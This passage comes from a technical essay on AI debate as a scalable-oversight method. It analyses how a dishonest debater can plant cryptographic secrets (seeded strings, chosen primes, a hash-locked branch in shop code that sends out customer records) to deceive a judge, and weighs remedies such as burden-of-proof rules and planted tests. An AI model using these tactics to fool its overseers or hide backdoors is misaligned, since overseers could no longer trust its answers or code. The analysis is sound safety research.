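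Barnes and colleagues imagine a more natural version, in which two debaters can count something exactly in short ranges but only estimate it in long ones. The dishonest debater inflates the total by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly, so each half of the range is too high by about 500. The honest debater can't detect an excess that small by estimating, so it has to choose a half at random. After ten halvings the expected excess is about one. If it takes 30 halvings to reach a range the debaters can count exactly, the dishonest debater's number for that range is probably correct.

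### The same lie with a known flaw

In the examples from physics, logic and counting, and in the argument about RSA-2048, neither debater knows where the error is. One change to the logic example would give the dishonest debater a planted secret. Instead of using digits of π, the dishonest debater picks a secret string of bits, publishes the output of a one-to-one one-way function on it, and lets *A*, *B* and *C* be statements about whether certain groups of those bits contain an odd number of ones. The honest debater still gives each statement a 50% chance, but the dishonest debater knows all three answers and therefore which claim is false, just as the maker of 8051 knew that 83 was a factor.

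The table compares what each debater knows in several arguments.

| Argument | Does the honest debater know the conclusion is false? | Does it know where the flaw is? | Does the dishonest debater know where the flaw is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli's principle shows that one pipe squirts farther | It is fairly sure | No | No |
| RSA-2048 has no factor in either of two ranges | Yes, from a primality test | No | No |
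| A number that the dishonest debater made from two primes has no factor in any of several ranges | Yes, from a primality test | No | Yes |
| A string that the dishonest debater made from a seed has no seed | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, unlike in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can't even say that the conclusion is wrong, so it has no particular reason to object.

Knowing where the flaw is also lets the dishonest debater steer away from it. Suppose an argument splits in two each round, one half contains the flaw, and a debater chooses which half to continue with. If neither debater knows which half is flawed, the debate has an even chance of following the flaw each round, and reaches it after ten rounds about once in a thousand times. If the dishonest debater knows and a coin decides who chooses each round, the debate follows the flaw only when the honest debater gets to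 choose and guesses correctly. This has a one in four chance of happening each round, so the debate reaches the flaw after ten rounds about once in a million times. If the dishonest debater always chooses, it can avoid the flaw in the first round. If the honest debater always chooses, the dishonest debater's knowledge doesn't affect the path. In debates hundreds of rounds deep, steering hardly matters because even a dishonest debater who doesn't know where the flaw is almost never gets caught.

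Barnes and Christiano's rules made a debater give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. The reason, Barnes explained to Filan, is that a debater that knows where its opponent went wrong can do this several times and earn all the points back when it reaches the mistake, while one that is attacking a sound argument just loses points. A planted secret reverses the advantage, because only the dishonest debater knows where the mistake is. It has to give up points only once, to move the debate into the half where all its claims are true.

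The secret also helps the dishonest debater decide where to put the false claim. In the RSA-2048 example, it can do no better than make both ranges equally likely. If it had made the number itself, it could use the earlier trick of denying that a narrow interval contains a factor, when the honest debater sees only a 1 in 500 chance that it does. Such estimates would be right on average if the liar didn't know the factors, since about one denial in 500 would be false, but a liar who knows them can make every denial false.

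A liar that knows where its flaw is can also choose when to concede. Under the 2019 rules, a debater facing an objection could either accept it as part of its own argument or contest it and let the outcome decide the debate. The liar can confidently contest harmless objections and, if one hits the flaw, accept it as a small correction before anyone looks further. A liar that doesn't know where its error is has to guess which objections are dangerous. The tactic works only if the rest of the argument can survive the correction. A debater whose whole answer is "this string has no seed" can't give that up without losing.

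A debater that plants a trapdoor knows a secret that questioning might reveal. When neither debater knows where the flaw is, as in an obfuscated argument, there is no such secret to find, and a dishonest debater who says "I don't know which step is wrong" is telling the truth. A debater with a planted secret has to lie about that as well. The two primes or the seed must also have existed somewhere before the debate reached them, whether in the debater's private reasoning, its internal state or the output of a program it ran. A judge can ask where the object came from, a developer can look for traces of how it was made, and either can question a saved copy of the debater. The liar may deny that there is a secret, so these checks may not expose it.

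### Which case the published arguments are about

Most published discussions concern flaws that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano make this part of their definition of an obfuscated argument. Buhl and colleagues define the term in nearly the same way, requiring that finding the flaw be infeasible for both debaters, and add that a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim broken into sub-claims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which one, so the opponent can only guess.

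The early experiments made the same assumption. Barnes and colleagues treated the two debaters as copies who know everything the other knows, so neither could hold a planted secret. Their closest example is a debate about whether any string of bits has a certain property. The honest debater has an argument that such a string exists, and the dishonest debater divides the possible strings into groups and says that none of the groups contains one. Barnes and colleagues specify that neither debater knows the string. If the dishonest debater had chosen the string first and built the property around it, the honest debater would still have to search for the string, but the dishonest debater would already know it.

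Flaws the liar knows are easy to mix up with flaws neither debater can find, because descriptions of the honest debater's difficulty often leave out what the liar knows. In their abstract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem as a computationally efficient dishonest strategy that forces the honest debater to solve an infeasible problem, which also fits a planted secret. Their detailed account is narrower and requires that neither debater can locate the error. Their example is the product of two randomly chosen primes, with its possible factors divided into ranges. It meets the narrower definition only if the dishonest debater didn't choose the primes.

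The distinction matters for their remedy, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's sub-claims and wins if neither can find a flaw. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to a debater who planted the flaw. Their formal guarantee also covers debaters who know more, but it does so by letting the opponent consult the liar's strategy while working out its probabilities.

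## Where a planted secret could enter a real debate

A planted secret helps a liar only if the object built around it enters the debate and the judge's answer depends on that object. The object can come with the question, be introduced by a debater during the argument, or be part of what is under review, such as a program or a design.

### The question already contains the object

Suppose the judge asks whether the smaller prime factor of a given 617-digit number ends in 3. A false claim about the factor would be a false answer to the question, but the dishonest debater didn't choose the number, so it has no secret to use. In the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, every debate starts with a question drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and neither debater can influence the draw.

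This protection depends on the questions coming from someone other than the debater. But developers use AI models to write some training questions, and people paste in documents that an AI system wrote earlier. If the debater wrote the question or document, it could have planted a secret in it. It would still need a way to get the secret back during the debate, such as a file it can read or a procedure it can repeat to regenerate the secret.

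### A debater brings the object in

A debater can introduce any object it likes, but it also has to show the judge that the object is relevant to the question. In the vacation debate, the debater arguing for Bali could publish a string made from a seed and deny that it has one. Nobody could refute the denial, but the judge would learn nothing about Bali. The debater could add that Bali is the better choice if the string has no seed, but it would have no good reason to offer for that connection.

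A planted object works better if it has a natural role in the argument. Say the question is whether a company's 100,000 expense claims are in order, and 3% of them are fraudulent. The dishonest debater shows the judge 200 claims, all in order, and says it drew them at random with a standard program and a seed it publishes. A random sample of 200 has about a 1 in 440 chance of missing all the fraud, so the debater privately tried hundreds of seeds and kept one that gave a sample with no fraud. The judge can rerun the program and get the same 200 claims, but can't see the seeds the debater discarded.

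The honest debater can answer this without knowing about the discarded seeds. It draws its own sample of 200 claims, which should contain about six fraudulent ones, and shows the judge one of them. When a planted object is only evidence for something else, an opponent can often present other evidence that the liar did not influence.

### The thing under review contains the object

In a code review like the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, one debater controls every line of the program, and the judge's question is about those lines. A liar in this position can plant anything in the code without having to explain why it is relevant.

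*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example from lawmaking. Robert Moses, who never held elected office, drafted New York State laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't realize how much. The post suggests countering such a drafter with an opponent who knows as much law. That could work for a statute, because a good enough lawyer can read the phrase and explain its effect, but legal or technical skill doesn't reveal the input that produced a hash.

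A plan can also hide a secret without any hash function. A debater that writes a factory's scheduling requirements can start with a timetable and choose requirements it meets. The debater can then claim that no timetable meets them all, so the factory has to drop a product. The same post describes this way of planting a solution for several kinds of combinatorial puzzle. A hidden timetable protects the lie less well than a hidden hash input, because scheduling software might find that timetable or another that works.

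A planted secret could also be in the fixed numbers of a technical design. Whoever picks those numbers may hold a trapdoor, as cryptographers warned in 2007 about a published American standard for generating random numbers.

### A program with a locked branch

Suppose a debater writes a program for an online shop, and the judge wants to know whether the program ever sends customer records to an outside address. The debater picks a random string of 16 letters and digits and stores its SHA-256 hash in the code. When a customer enters a 16-character coupon code, the program hashes the entry and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, the program sends all the records to an outside address. The debater tells the judge that the program never does this.

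There are about 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible coupon codes, so a reviewer who tried a trillion per second would need about 1.5 billion years to get through them. Attacks on the hash function don't help either. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) gives working inputs for versions of SHA-256 cut down from 64 steps to 19 and 20, including inputs that produce the full function's output for "abc".

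The usual way to attack a program in a debate starts with an input that makes it go wrong. The honest reviewer can't find one here, because the program correctly handles every coupon code the reviewer tries and passes any ordinary set of tests.

But the reviewer can read the code and show the judge that one line compares a hash and the next line sends out the records, while saying that it doesn't know what would trigger this. Whether that wins the debate depends on the judge's question.

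If the question is whether the shop should install the program, the judge can reject it because of the visible branch, without learning the code. A shop has no use for a branch that mails its records to a stranger when someone enters a particular coupon code. If the branch never runs, deleting it changes nothing, so an honest author has no reason to keep it.

The reviewer is in a weaker position if the question is whether any coupon code would make the program send the records. The author can say that the stored value came from coin flips and that no code matches it. The 16-character limit makes this believable, as the 30-letter limit did earlier, because the chance that a random 256-bit value has a matching code that short is only about 2⁻¹⁶¹. The reviewer can reasonably suspect that nobody would write such a branch without knowing how to open it, but this doesn't prove that a matching code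 exists.

The comparison can also have an innocent purpose. A shop might ask for a program that stores the hash of an administrator's password and lets anyone who types the password export the customer records. An honest and a dishonest version of this program can be identical except for the stored hash, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading the code. The administrator can test the program by typing a password that only they know. If it works and the program accepts no other hash, the author has no password of its own. This test doesn't help if the author supplied the password.

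A more careful liar could hide what the branch does as well as what opens it. It could encrypt the instructions that send out the records, with the coupon code as the key. The reviewer would see a block of unreadable data and a line that decrypts and runs it. The reviewer could still object that the program runs code nobody can inspect, which should be enough to stop the shop from installing it, but couldn't tell that the code sends out customer records. Other objects may give a reviewer even less evidence, since cryptographers showed in 2022 that whoever trains certain neural networks can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the network reveals.

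Visible code doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a debate over a program that passed all ten of its tests. Both debaters described its workings correctly, but the judge model ruled that the program was wrong because of a bug it had made up. The line just above the supposed bug prevented it. The judge's instructions had told it to construct its own counterexample, which seems to have encouraged the invention. In the shop program, a judge could follow such an instruction honestly and find no counterexample. If it then took that failure as a sign that the program was safe, the liar would win.

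### Can models make and use such secrets?

A debater that can run ordinary software can make a secret almost instantly. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) calls hashing a whole novel, piece by piece, "near-instantaneous". A desktop computer usually finds the primes for a 2048-bit RSA number in about a second or less.

Without software, a language model has to do the arithmetic itself, and multiplying two 309-digit primes by hand takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models the easier task of adding two numbers, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most of the models tested already made errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code.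 Its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

Newer models are better at multiplication. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, tested 67 models on seven products, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including nine digits by nine digits, which takes 81 single-digit multiplications. Small models are still far behind. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that the open model Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right and Gemma 4 E2B only 2.6%.

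If neither debater has software, a much smaller secret might be enough. A debater could multiply two nine-digit primes, and its opponent would struggle to factor the 18-digit product unaided, but a judge with a laptop could factor it in a moment. The debater would also have to find the primes. Checking that a nine-digit number is prime by trial division can take about 3,400 divisions. If the debater instead recalls a well-known prime, its opponent may remember it too.

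A remembered hash also makes a poor secret, because an opponent trained on the same text may remember it too. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) assumes, in designing a test of tool use, that a model may remember the hash of a common string like "hello" but can't compute the hash of a new one.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, show that a model can sometimes compute a new hash when software tools do the arithmetic. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute the older hash function MD5 in 196 steps. The model had to copy four 32-bit numbers correctly from each step to the next. Pai and Xian report a 62% success rate with one provider of the model, 21 correct hashes out of 34. Another 71 runs with that provider produced no hash, so the model succeeded in one run out of five. A model that got each step right 99% of the time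 would get all 196 steps right only about 14% of the time.

In a harder version, a second instance of the same model replaced the tools and took the majority answer from three attempts at each piece of arithmetic. Pai and Xian report that the two instances computed the hash from scratch, but give no success rate for complete runs. A debater that made a secret this way would leave hundreds of steps of written work beginning with the secret, so a developer who could read that work would see the secret.

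No published experiment appears to have had a debater plant a cryptographic secret and lie about it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites three sets of debate experiments with language models, from 2023 and 2024, as some evidence that debate helps weaker judges check the work of other models. None of them involved planted secrets. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied debate and hidden flaws in code, but in separate games. The debaters argued about questions from four existing datasets, so they could not build the question around a secret. The other game used 225 Python programs to measure how well models could create and spot backdoors.

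### How often a real question would turn on a secret

The questions people want help with, such as whether caffeine helps students learn, rarely depend on cryptographic facts like the factors of a large number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that their RSA-2048 example would be a problem in a real debate.

However, a liar chooses its own arguments. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for physics questions is good evidence that a liar can steer an ordinary question toward claims that are hard to check. But none of their physics arguments contained a planted secret, so the recipe is weaker evidence that a liar could find a believable place for one.

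A discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests why this might be hard. One commenter suspected that obfuscated arguments are easy to construct with prime numbers but might be hard to construct elsewhere. A reply pointed out that in a task like finding the best of something, an opponent with more time can find a better answer. Factoring is different because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is very wide. An opponent who suspects a medical study can learn more by reading it closely, but trying a billion wrong coupon codes brings the reviewer of the shop program no closer to the right one.

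The objection seems mostly right for questions about vacations, caffeine or physics. It is much weaker for software, where stored hashes, encryption keys and random-looking constants are ordinary and the liar may have written the code. Even if such secrets are rare in honest work, a trained debater could still use them often, because training reinforces whatever wins. A debater that won coding debates by planting a secret would have a strong incentive to plant more.

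## Making the debater who asserts a claim prove it

A debater can win with a planted secret only if the judge accepts an unproved claim. The obvious remedy is for the judge to rule against any debater who asserts something without proving it. This defeats lies about the factors of a number, but for hash outputs and random-looking strings it rejects true claims along with false ones.

### Who wins when nothing is settled

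Every debate needs a default rule for claims that one side hasn't proved and the other hasn't refuted. Several published designs accept such claims. OpenAI's 2019 rules let an argument stand if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a later protocol in which the claimant wins if its opponent never objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep this default after training, when no person is judging, so the developer would trust the claimant's answer unless the opponent pointed to a flaw.

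Accepting an unchallenged claim by default makes sense when the opponent would have found any flaw in it. In the debate over how many primes are below 16, an honest opponent who stays silent has checked the count and agrees with it. But when a claim is about a planted string, an honest opponent can't point to a flaw even if the claim is false, so the judge learns nothing from its silence.

Suppose that 1,000 debates each depend on a 256-bit string, and in each one a debater claims that the string has no 128-bit seed. Coin flips produced 990 of the strings, and dishonest debaters made the other 10 from seeds. Nobody can prove the 990 true claims, and only the dishonest debaters have the seeds that would refute the other 10.

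| Default rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless refuted | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| Reject unless proved | 0 | 0 | 990 |

Accepting unproven claims looks far better than rejecting them if all errors count the same. The two rules do equal harm if accepting one lie is as bad as rejecting 99 truths, and accepting a lie could easily be worse than that in a review of software that holds customer records.

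The 1% rate of lies is also a poor guide to future rates, because debaters control how often they lie. If the judge accepts by default, a debater who plants a string and denies that the string has a seed wins every time, so training would reinforce planting. If debaters planted 500 of the next 1,000 strings, accepting by default would produce 500 wrong verdicts. Rejecting by default would let no lies through, however many strings the debaters planted.

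Even if the rate stayed at 1%, the liar could choose which debates to lie in. If only ten of the thousand debates concerned anything important, the liar could plant its strings in those ten, and the judge would be right 99% of the time but wrong in every debate that mattered. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contrasts guarantees that hold on average over a distribution of questions with guarantees for each individual question. An average guarantee lets debaters be dishonest on a small fraction of questions, so it offers little protection if a liar can choose which questions those are.

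Rejecting unproved claims by default can make a false answer win. If two debaters must argue yes and no on the question "does this string have a seed?", rejecting an unproved "no" means that "yes" wins, though it is equally unproved and is false for 990 of the strings. The judge therefore needs a third verdict, "not established", that gives neither side a win. Even this can help a liar, since a debater about to lose would rather have a draw. The harm is smaller when the string is only one of many pieces of evidence, because the judge can ignore the unproved claim and decide on the rest.

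### Writing out every step

Requiring proof seems to defeat the purpose of debate, since the judge can't read long proofs. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a way around this called doubly-efficient debate. The name refers to the honest debater and the judge, who can both do their part with feasible work. In its simplest form, all parties agree on a program that would answer the question, and then:

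1. The claimant writes out every step of the program's run, ending in the answer it claims.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the few earlier steps it depends on. The claimant wins if the step is right, and the opponent wins if it isn't.

Suppose a debater builds 8051 from the primes 83 and 97, then claims that it has no factor between 80 and 89. The agreed program divides 8051 by each number in that range, records the remainders, and outputs "no factor" if none of them is zero. The true remainders are 51, 32, 15, 0, 71, 61, 53, 47, 43 and 41. Writing them all down correctly would disprove the claim, so the liar changes the fourth to 1. The honest debater repeats the ten divisions and points to the fourth remainder. The judge multiplies 83 by 97, gets 8051, and rules against the liar.

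The liar could put the false step somewhere else, by skipping from 82 to 84 or by listing the right remainders and then writing "no factor" anyway. But correct steps always lead to the true answer, so any run that ends in a false answer must contain a wrong step. The honest debater can find that step by running the program itself. It doesn't need to know that anyone planted 83, because it will discover the factor when it tests 83.

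For a 2048-bit number and an interval containing about 2¹⁰¹³ candidates, the same program would need one line per candidate. Nobody can write that much, so the liar can't submit a proof and the judge rejects its claim. Knowing the factors doesn't help it find a shorter proof, because a false claim has no correct proof of any length.

The theorem behind this implicitly covers planted secrets, because it guarantees that the honest debater wins even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, which could work out any secret itself. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, so a liar gains nothing by choosing which question to debate.

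The theorem assumes that the agreed program is a correct test for the question. In the shop example, a debater can use this protocol to prove what the program does with one coupon code. To prove that no code makes the program send out the customer records, the debater would have to write out about 4.8 × 10²⁸ runs or find a different argument.

### What the work costs

If the agreed program takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps. For a program of a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the debater needs about 20 million steps. The extra factor comes from tracking positions in the run, since each takes about log *T* bits to name. The judge consults human judgement a constant number of times, however long the program runs. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' comparison, the 2018 proposal allowed the honest debater unlimited computation and let the number of human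 judgements grow as a power of *T*.

Calling the judge's work constant leaves out some of what the judge reads. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit the judge reads when one debater writes out the value of every gate in a logic circuit and the other names a wrong one. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed gate, one gives its claimed value, and two give its inputs. Some of this reading is unavoidable, because the judge must read at least log *n* bits to answer any question that depends on all *n* bits of the input. The count also ignores the length of what the debaters write, which could be enormous.

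For programs that use little memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another version that repeatedly halves the computation instead. The claimant states what the machine's memory looks like halfway through, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left. A million-step computation takes 20 halvings. The opponent can run the program, so it always knows which half is wrong, unlike in the similar recursive debates that obfuscated arguments defeat.

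Even with a written proof, the judge needs an opponent to find errors, because a judge who checked one random line of a million-line proof would almost certainly miss a single error. Complexity theorists know how to rewrite a proof so that checking three randomly chosen bits gives real evidence of an error. But their theorem needs a mathematically exact definition of a correct proof, so it fails when some steps consist of asking a person for an opinion, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. An opponent can point to an error in these steps too.

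People's opinions differ, so the protocol lets the claimant state probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study, saying there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects to this step, human raters look at the study. The claimant wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

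The number of judgements in this version is constant but very large. In the proof, the judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 opinions on the disputed step, where *d* is 150*K* and *K* limits how much small errors in people's opinions can change the final result. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million opinions. The proof only needs the number to be fixed, so a practical version could probably use fewer. The proof also guarantees only that a true claim wins with at least 60% probability and a false one with at most 40%, so the debate has to be repeated many times to get a reliable verdict.

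A larger burden falls on the honest claimant, who has to write everything down. In a code review, for example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their paper on prover-estimator debate that the debater who wrote the program would have to document how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice compared with recursive debate, which examines only a small part of the argument.

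A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post had already suggested something similar. Both debaters would write out a detailed argument at the start, and each could then quote the other's text and demand support for it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only when the full argument is short enough to write down.

Many true beliefs don't meet that condition, including those that experts hold from long experience, so a strict burden of proof would reject many good answers that have nothing to do with cryptography. Powerful AI systems could make this worse if they learn to do quick computations that have no explanation short enough for people to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can handle such computations while keeping honest play feasible.

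### When the liar holds the witness

The protocol has a version for claims that something exists, such as a seed that generates a given string. The claimant first produces the thing claimed to exist, called the witness, and then writes out the computation that checks it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works when the honest claimant is "given a witness". That condition fails when the lying debater has planted the secret, because the honest debater doesn't have it.

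The table shows what happens when one debater claims that a string has a seed and the other denies it.

| Does the string have a seed? | Who says it does? | Does that debater hold the seed? | Who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Honest debater | Yes | Honest debater |
| Yes, the liar planted it | Honest debater | No | Dishonest debater |
| No | Dishonest debater | There is none | Honest debater |

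The last two rows follow the pattern of the table of random bits, where a liar could safely deny that a row of zeros existed but couldn't invent one. If the liar invents a seed, the honest debater exposes it by naming the step where the check fails.

On the thousand strings, this version gets the 990 random ones right and the 10 planted ones wrong, just as accepting every denial by default would. The theorem is still correct, because it does not guarantee that an honest debater without the witness will win.

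If the debater who denies that a seed exists has to prove it, the judge would again reject 990 true claims to stop 10 lies. Proving it means checking all 2¹²⁸ seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion per second.

### What efficient debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about the class MA marks the limit of this approach. The initials stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard, can find any proof but may be lying, and Arthur has limited time but can toss coins while he checks what Merlin gives him. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

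- When the answer is yes, there is a witness that Arthur accepts with probability above 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proposed witness with probability below 1/3.

If Arthur repeats the check 101 times independently and goes with the majority result, the chance that he is wrong is well under one in a thousand. NP is the special case in which Arthur needs no coins and never errs. Many theorists suspect that the coins add no power and the two classes are the same, but nobody has proved it.

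For example, to check that 83 and 97 are the prime factors of 8051, Arthur multiplies them and tests each for primality. If he uses the Miller–Rabin test, each round has at most a 1 in 4 chance of missing a composite number, so the chance of missing one after 20 rounds is below one in a trillion.

Barnes and Christiano named MA as the limit when debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, and a short argument shows why for protocols like doubly-efficient debate. Suppose a debate reliably settles some problem, and both honest strategies take polynomial time once the claimant has its witness. Then Arthur, the verifier in MA, could take the witness, play both honest debaters himself and apply the judge's rules. If the answer is yes, the honest claimant with a good witness beats every opponent, including the one Arthur plays. If the answer is no, the honest opponent beats every claimant,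 whatever witness the claimant has. Arthur would be right as often as the debate is, so the problem is in MA.

Arthur might have to consult human judgement at every step to do this, while the debate requires it only a fixed number of times. Debate between efficient debaters therefore saves the judge a lot of work, but it can only settle questions that a patient checker with the same witness could also settle.

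That is a much smaller range than the 2018 theorem covers. Perfect play in Go, for example, appears to fall outside MA, because nobody knows a short proof that one side can force a win from a given position. A claimant would have to cover every reply the opponent might make at every turn.

Membership in MA also doesn't protect the honest debater. Deciding whether a string has a seed is in NP, and therefore in MA, because the seed is a short witness. But MA only requires that a witness exist, and Merlin can always find it. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can't find the seed, so it still loses to a liar who planted the string.

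### Claims with a proof on either side

Requiring claimants to prove what they say defeats some lies that rely on planted secrets. These lies concern problems where a short proof exists whether the answer is yes or no. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this class as NTIME(*T*) ∩ coNTIME(*T*). It contains the problems that are in both NTIME(*T*), where every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in *T* steps, and coNTIME(*T*), where every "no" answer has one. In the paper, the checker may also consult human judgement.

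The judge can ask a debater to prove either a yes or a no answer to a question about a number's factors. The proof is the complete list of prime factors, since every number has only one. Once the judge has confirmed that 83 and 97 are prime and multiply to 8051, it can tell whether 8051 has a factor between 80 and 89, whether the smaller prime factor ends in 3, and anything else that is easy to compute from the list.

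The debater who built 8051 now can't win by claiming that 8051 has no factor between 80 and 89. If it submits the true factors, 83 and 97, it refutes its own claim. If it submits two other primes, their product won't be 8051. If it says that 8051 is itself prime, a primality test shows that this is false, and if it submits nothing, the judge rejects the claim. The same reasoning applies to 2048-bit numbers.

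Requiring the debater who asserts a claim to prove it also works for lies about the input to a one-to-one function, because a debater who knows the input can reveal it. If two inputs could give the same output, a liar might have prepared two such inputs, one supporting each answer, so revealing one would not show which answer was correct.

The rule has two drawbacks for these claims. An honest debater who made a number has to publish its factors to prove anything about them, which makes the number useless as an encryption key, unless the debater uses one of the known cryptographic methods for proving such facts without revealing the factors. And a debater who didn't make the number can't prove anything about its factors. For a number like RSA-2048, which neither debater made, "not established" is a fair verdict, because neither of them knows the answer. The verdict is less satisfying for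 a number the liar made. The liar can no longer win by denying that there is a factor in the interval, but the honest debater who says there is one can't prove it either.

Denials about hash inputs and seeds don't belong to this group, because true ones have no known short proof. No one has shown that such proofs are impossible. If NP equaled coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, every such true denial would have one. Most complexity theorists don't expect that, and even then an honest debater would still have to find the proof.

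Some denials can be proved, though. For a random network of a million points, a standard calculation on the table of connections shows that no clique can be larger than about 2,000 points. An honest debater can therefore prove that the network has no clique of 5,000, but nobody knows a comparable proof that rules out a clique of 200.

Sometimes the claimant can change the object so that the claim becomes provable. The author of the shop program can delete the locked branch and then show, line by line, that none of the remaining code sends out customer records. This doesn't work for the version with an administrator's password, because that version needs its stored hash.

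## Testing a debater on problems its opponent planted

A strict burden of proof rules out every argument that is too long to write out, including many good ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a less restrictive check, in which the honest debater, rather than the lying one, holds the planted secret. The honest debater makes up a problem, keeps the solution to itself, and puts the problem to a copy of its opponent. If the copy claims an answer it can't have, the honest debater reveals the solution.

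The post proposed this in 2024 as a remedy for obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the flaw. It is much less effective against a lying debater who planted the flaw.

### Claiming to know

In the post's model, a debater can answer a sub-question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It can use quick methods that a judge can't follow, but anyone can expand the resulting answer into a longer series of steps that a person can check. Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 such answers, and each takes 1,000 checkable steps to justify. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the opponent picks one doubtful answer and the debater justifies only that one, the debate takes about 2,000 steps. With a third level of the same size, writing everything out takes a billion steps and the debate takes about 3,000.

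This saving depends on the opponent knowing which answer to pick. A dishonest debater can break the problem into 1,000 sub-questions that neither side can answer and write "no" beside each, when one should be "yes". The opponent then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong answer. But the liar has also claimed to know 1,000 things it doesn't know, and the planted test checks that claim.

Suppose the dishonest debater divides the possible factors of 8051 into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The numbers here are small stand-ins for ones too large to factor. The honest debater privately multiplies 61 by 89 to get 5429. It then asks a copy of its opponent with no memory of the debate whether 5429 has a factor between 60 and 69. If the copy says no, the honest debater reveals 61, and the judge can check that it divides 5429.

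The copy has to be fresh because a debater that remembered the debate would see that 5429 isn't the number under discussion and know it was being tested. A fresh copy sees one question and can't tell where the number came from. If it always denies that there is a factor, the honest debater catches it every time by asking about the interval with the factor. If it always says yes, it fails on an interval without one. If it answers at random, it passes half the time, but if the rules allowed ten tests, it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

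### The conditions and the rules

The proposal needs two things to be true of the problems that come up in a debate:

- The opponent can make up a problem together with a witness that lets it find the answer, even though the debater can't answer the problem.
- The debater can't tell these made-up problems from the real ones.

If the made-up problems look different from the real ones, the debater can bluff about the real ones and truthfully say "I don't know" to the made-up ones. For example, if the numbers in real debates always have 617 digits and the test numbers have 300, counting digits is enough to tell them apart. Even a slight difference in how the opponent picks its primes might reveal which problems are tests.

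When both conditions hold, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* changes the rules of recursive debate as follows:

1. The debater writes out its argument, including its answers to all the sub-questions.
2. The opponent either names a sub-question that it says the debater got wrong, or makes up a problem with a secret solution and puts it to a fresh copy of the debater.
3. If the copy claims to know the answer to the made-up problem, the opponent may continue the debate on that problem. Otherwise, it must pick a sub-question from the debater's argument.
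4. The debater writes out its justification for the disputed answer, and the debate continues in the same way until it reaches a step that the judge can decide.

The made-up problem reverses the usual advantage because the honest debater now knows which half of each interval contains the factor. When the dishonest debater splits 60 to 69 in half, the honest debater picks the lower half, and after a few more splits the dishonest debater is left claiming that 61 does not divide 5429.

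A debater that can answer the sub-questions in its argument should also be able to answer similar ones that its opponent makes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later formally defined this ability. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to the debater. A way of breaking down a problem is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in 𝒜 answers the original question and every sub-question correctly for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions that come up. A planted test is one way to look for this property without reading the whole argument.

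Planted tests could also supply evidence that was missing from the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano noted that an obfuscated argument works only if the honest debater can't convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The honest debater could insert an error into a similar argument and show that a copy of its opponent finds it. The opponent's failure to find an error in the real argument would then be good evidence that there is none.

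### Which problems an opponent can plant

The post gives a counterexample based on proof of work, the kind of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. Let *h* be a hash function that turns 2*n* bits into *n* bits. The question gives a random *n*-bit string *x* and asks for an *n*-bit string *w* such that *h*(*x*, *w*) equals a fixed output, such as all zeros. (Bitcoin's version only requires the output to begin with enough zeros.) With *n* = 128, there are 2¹²⁸ possible strings *w* and 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, so about 37% of the possible *x* have no solution, and a debater could plausibly claim either that a solution exists or that none does.

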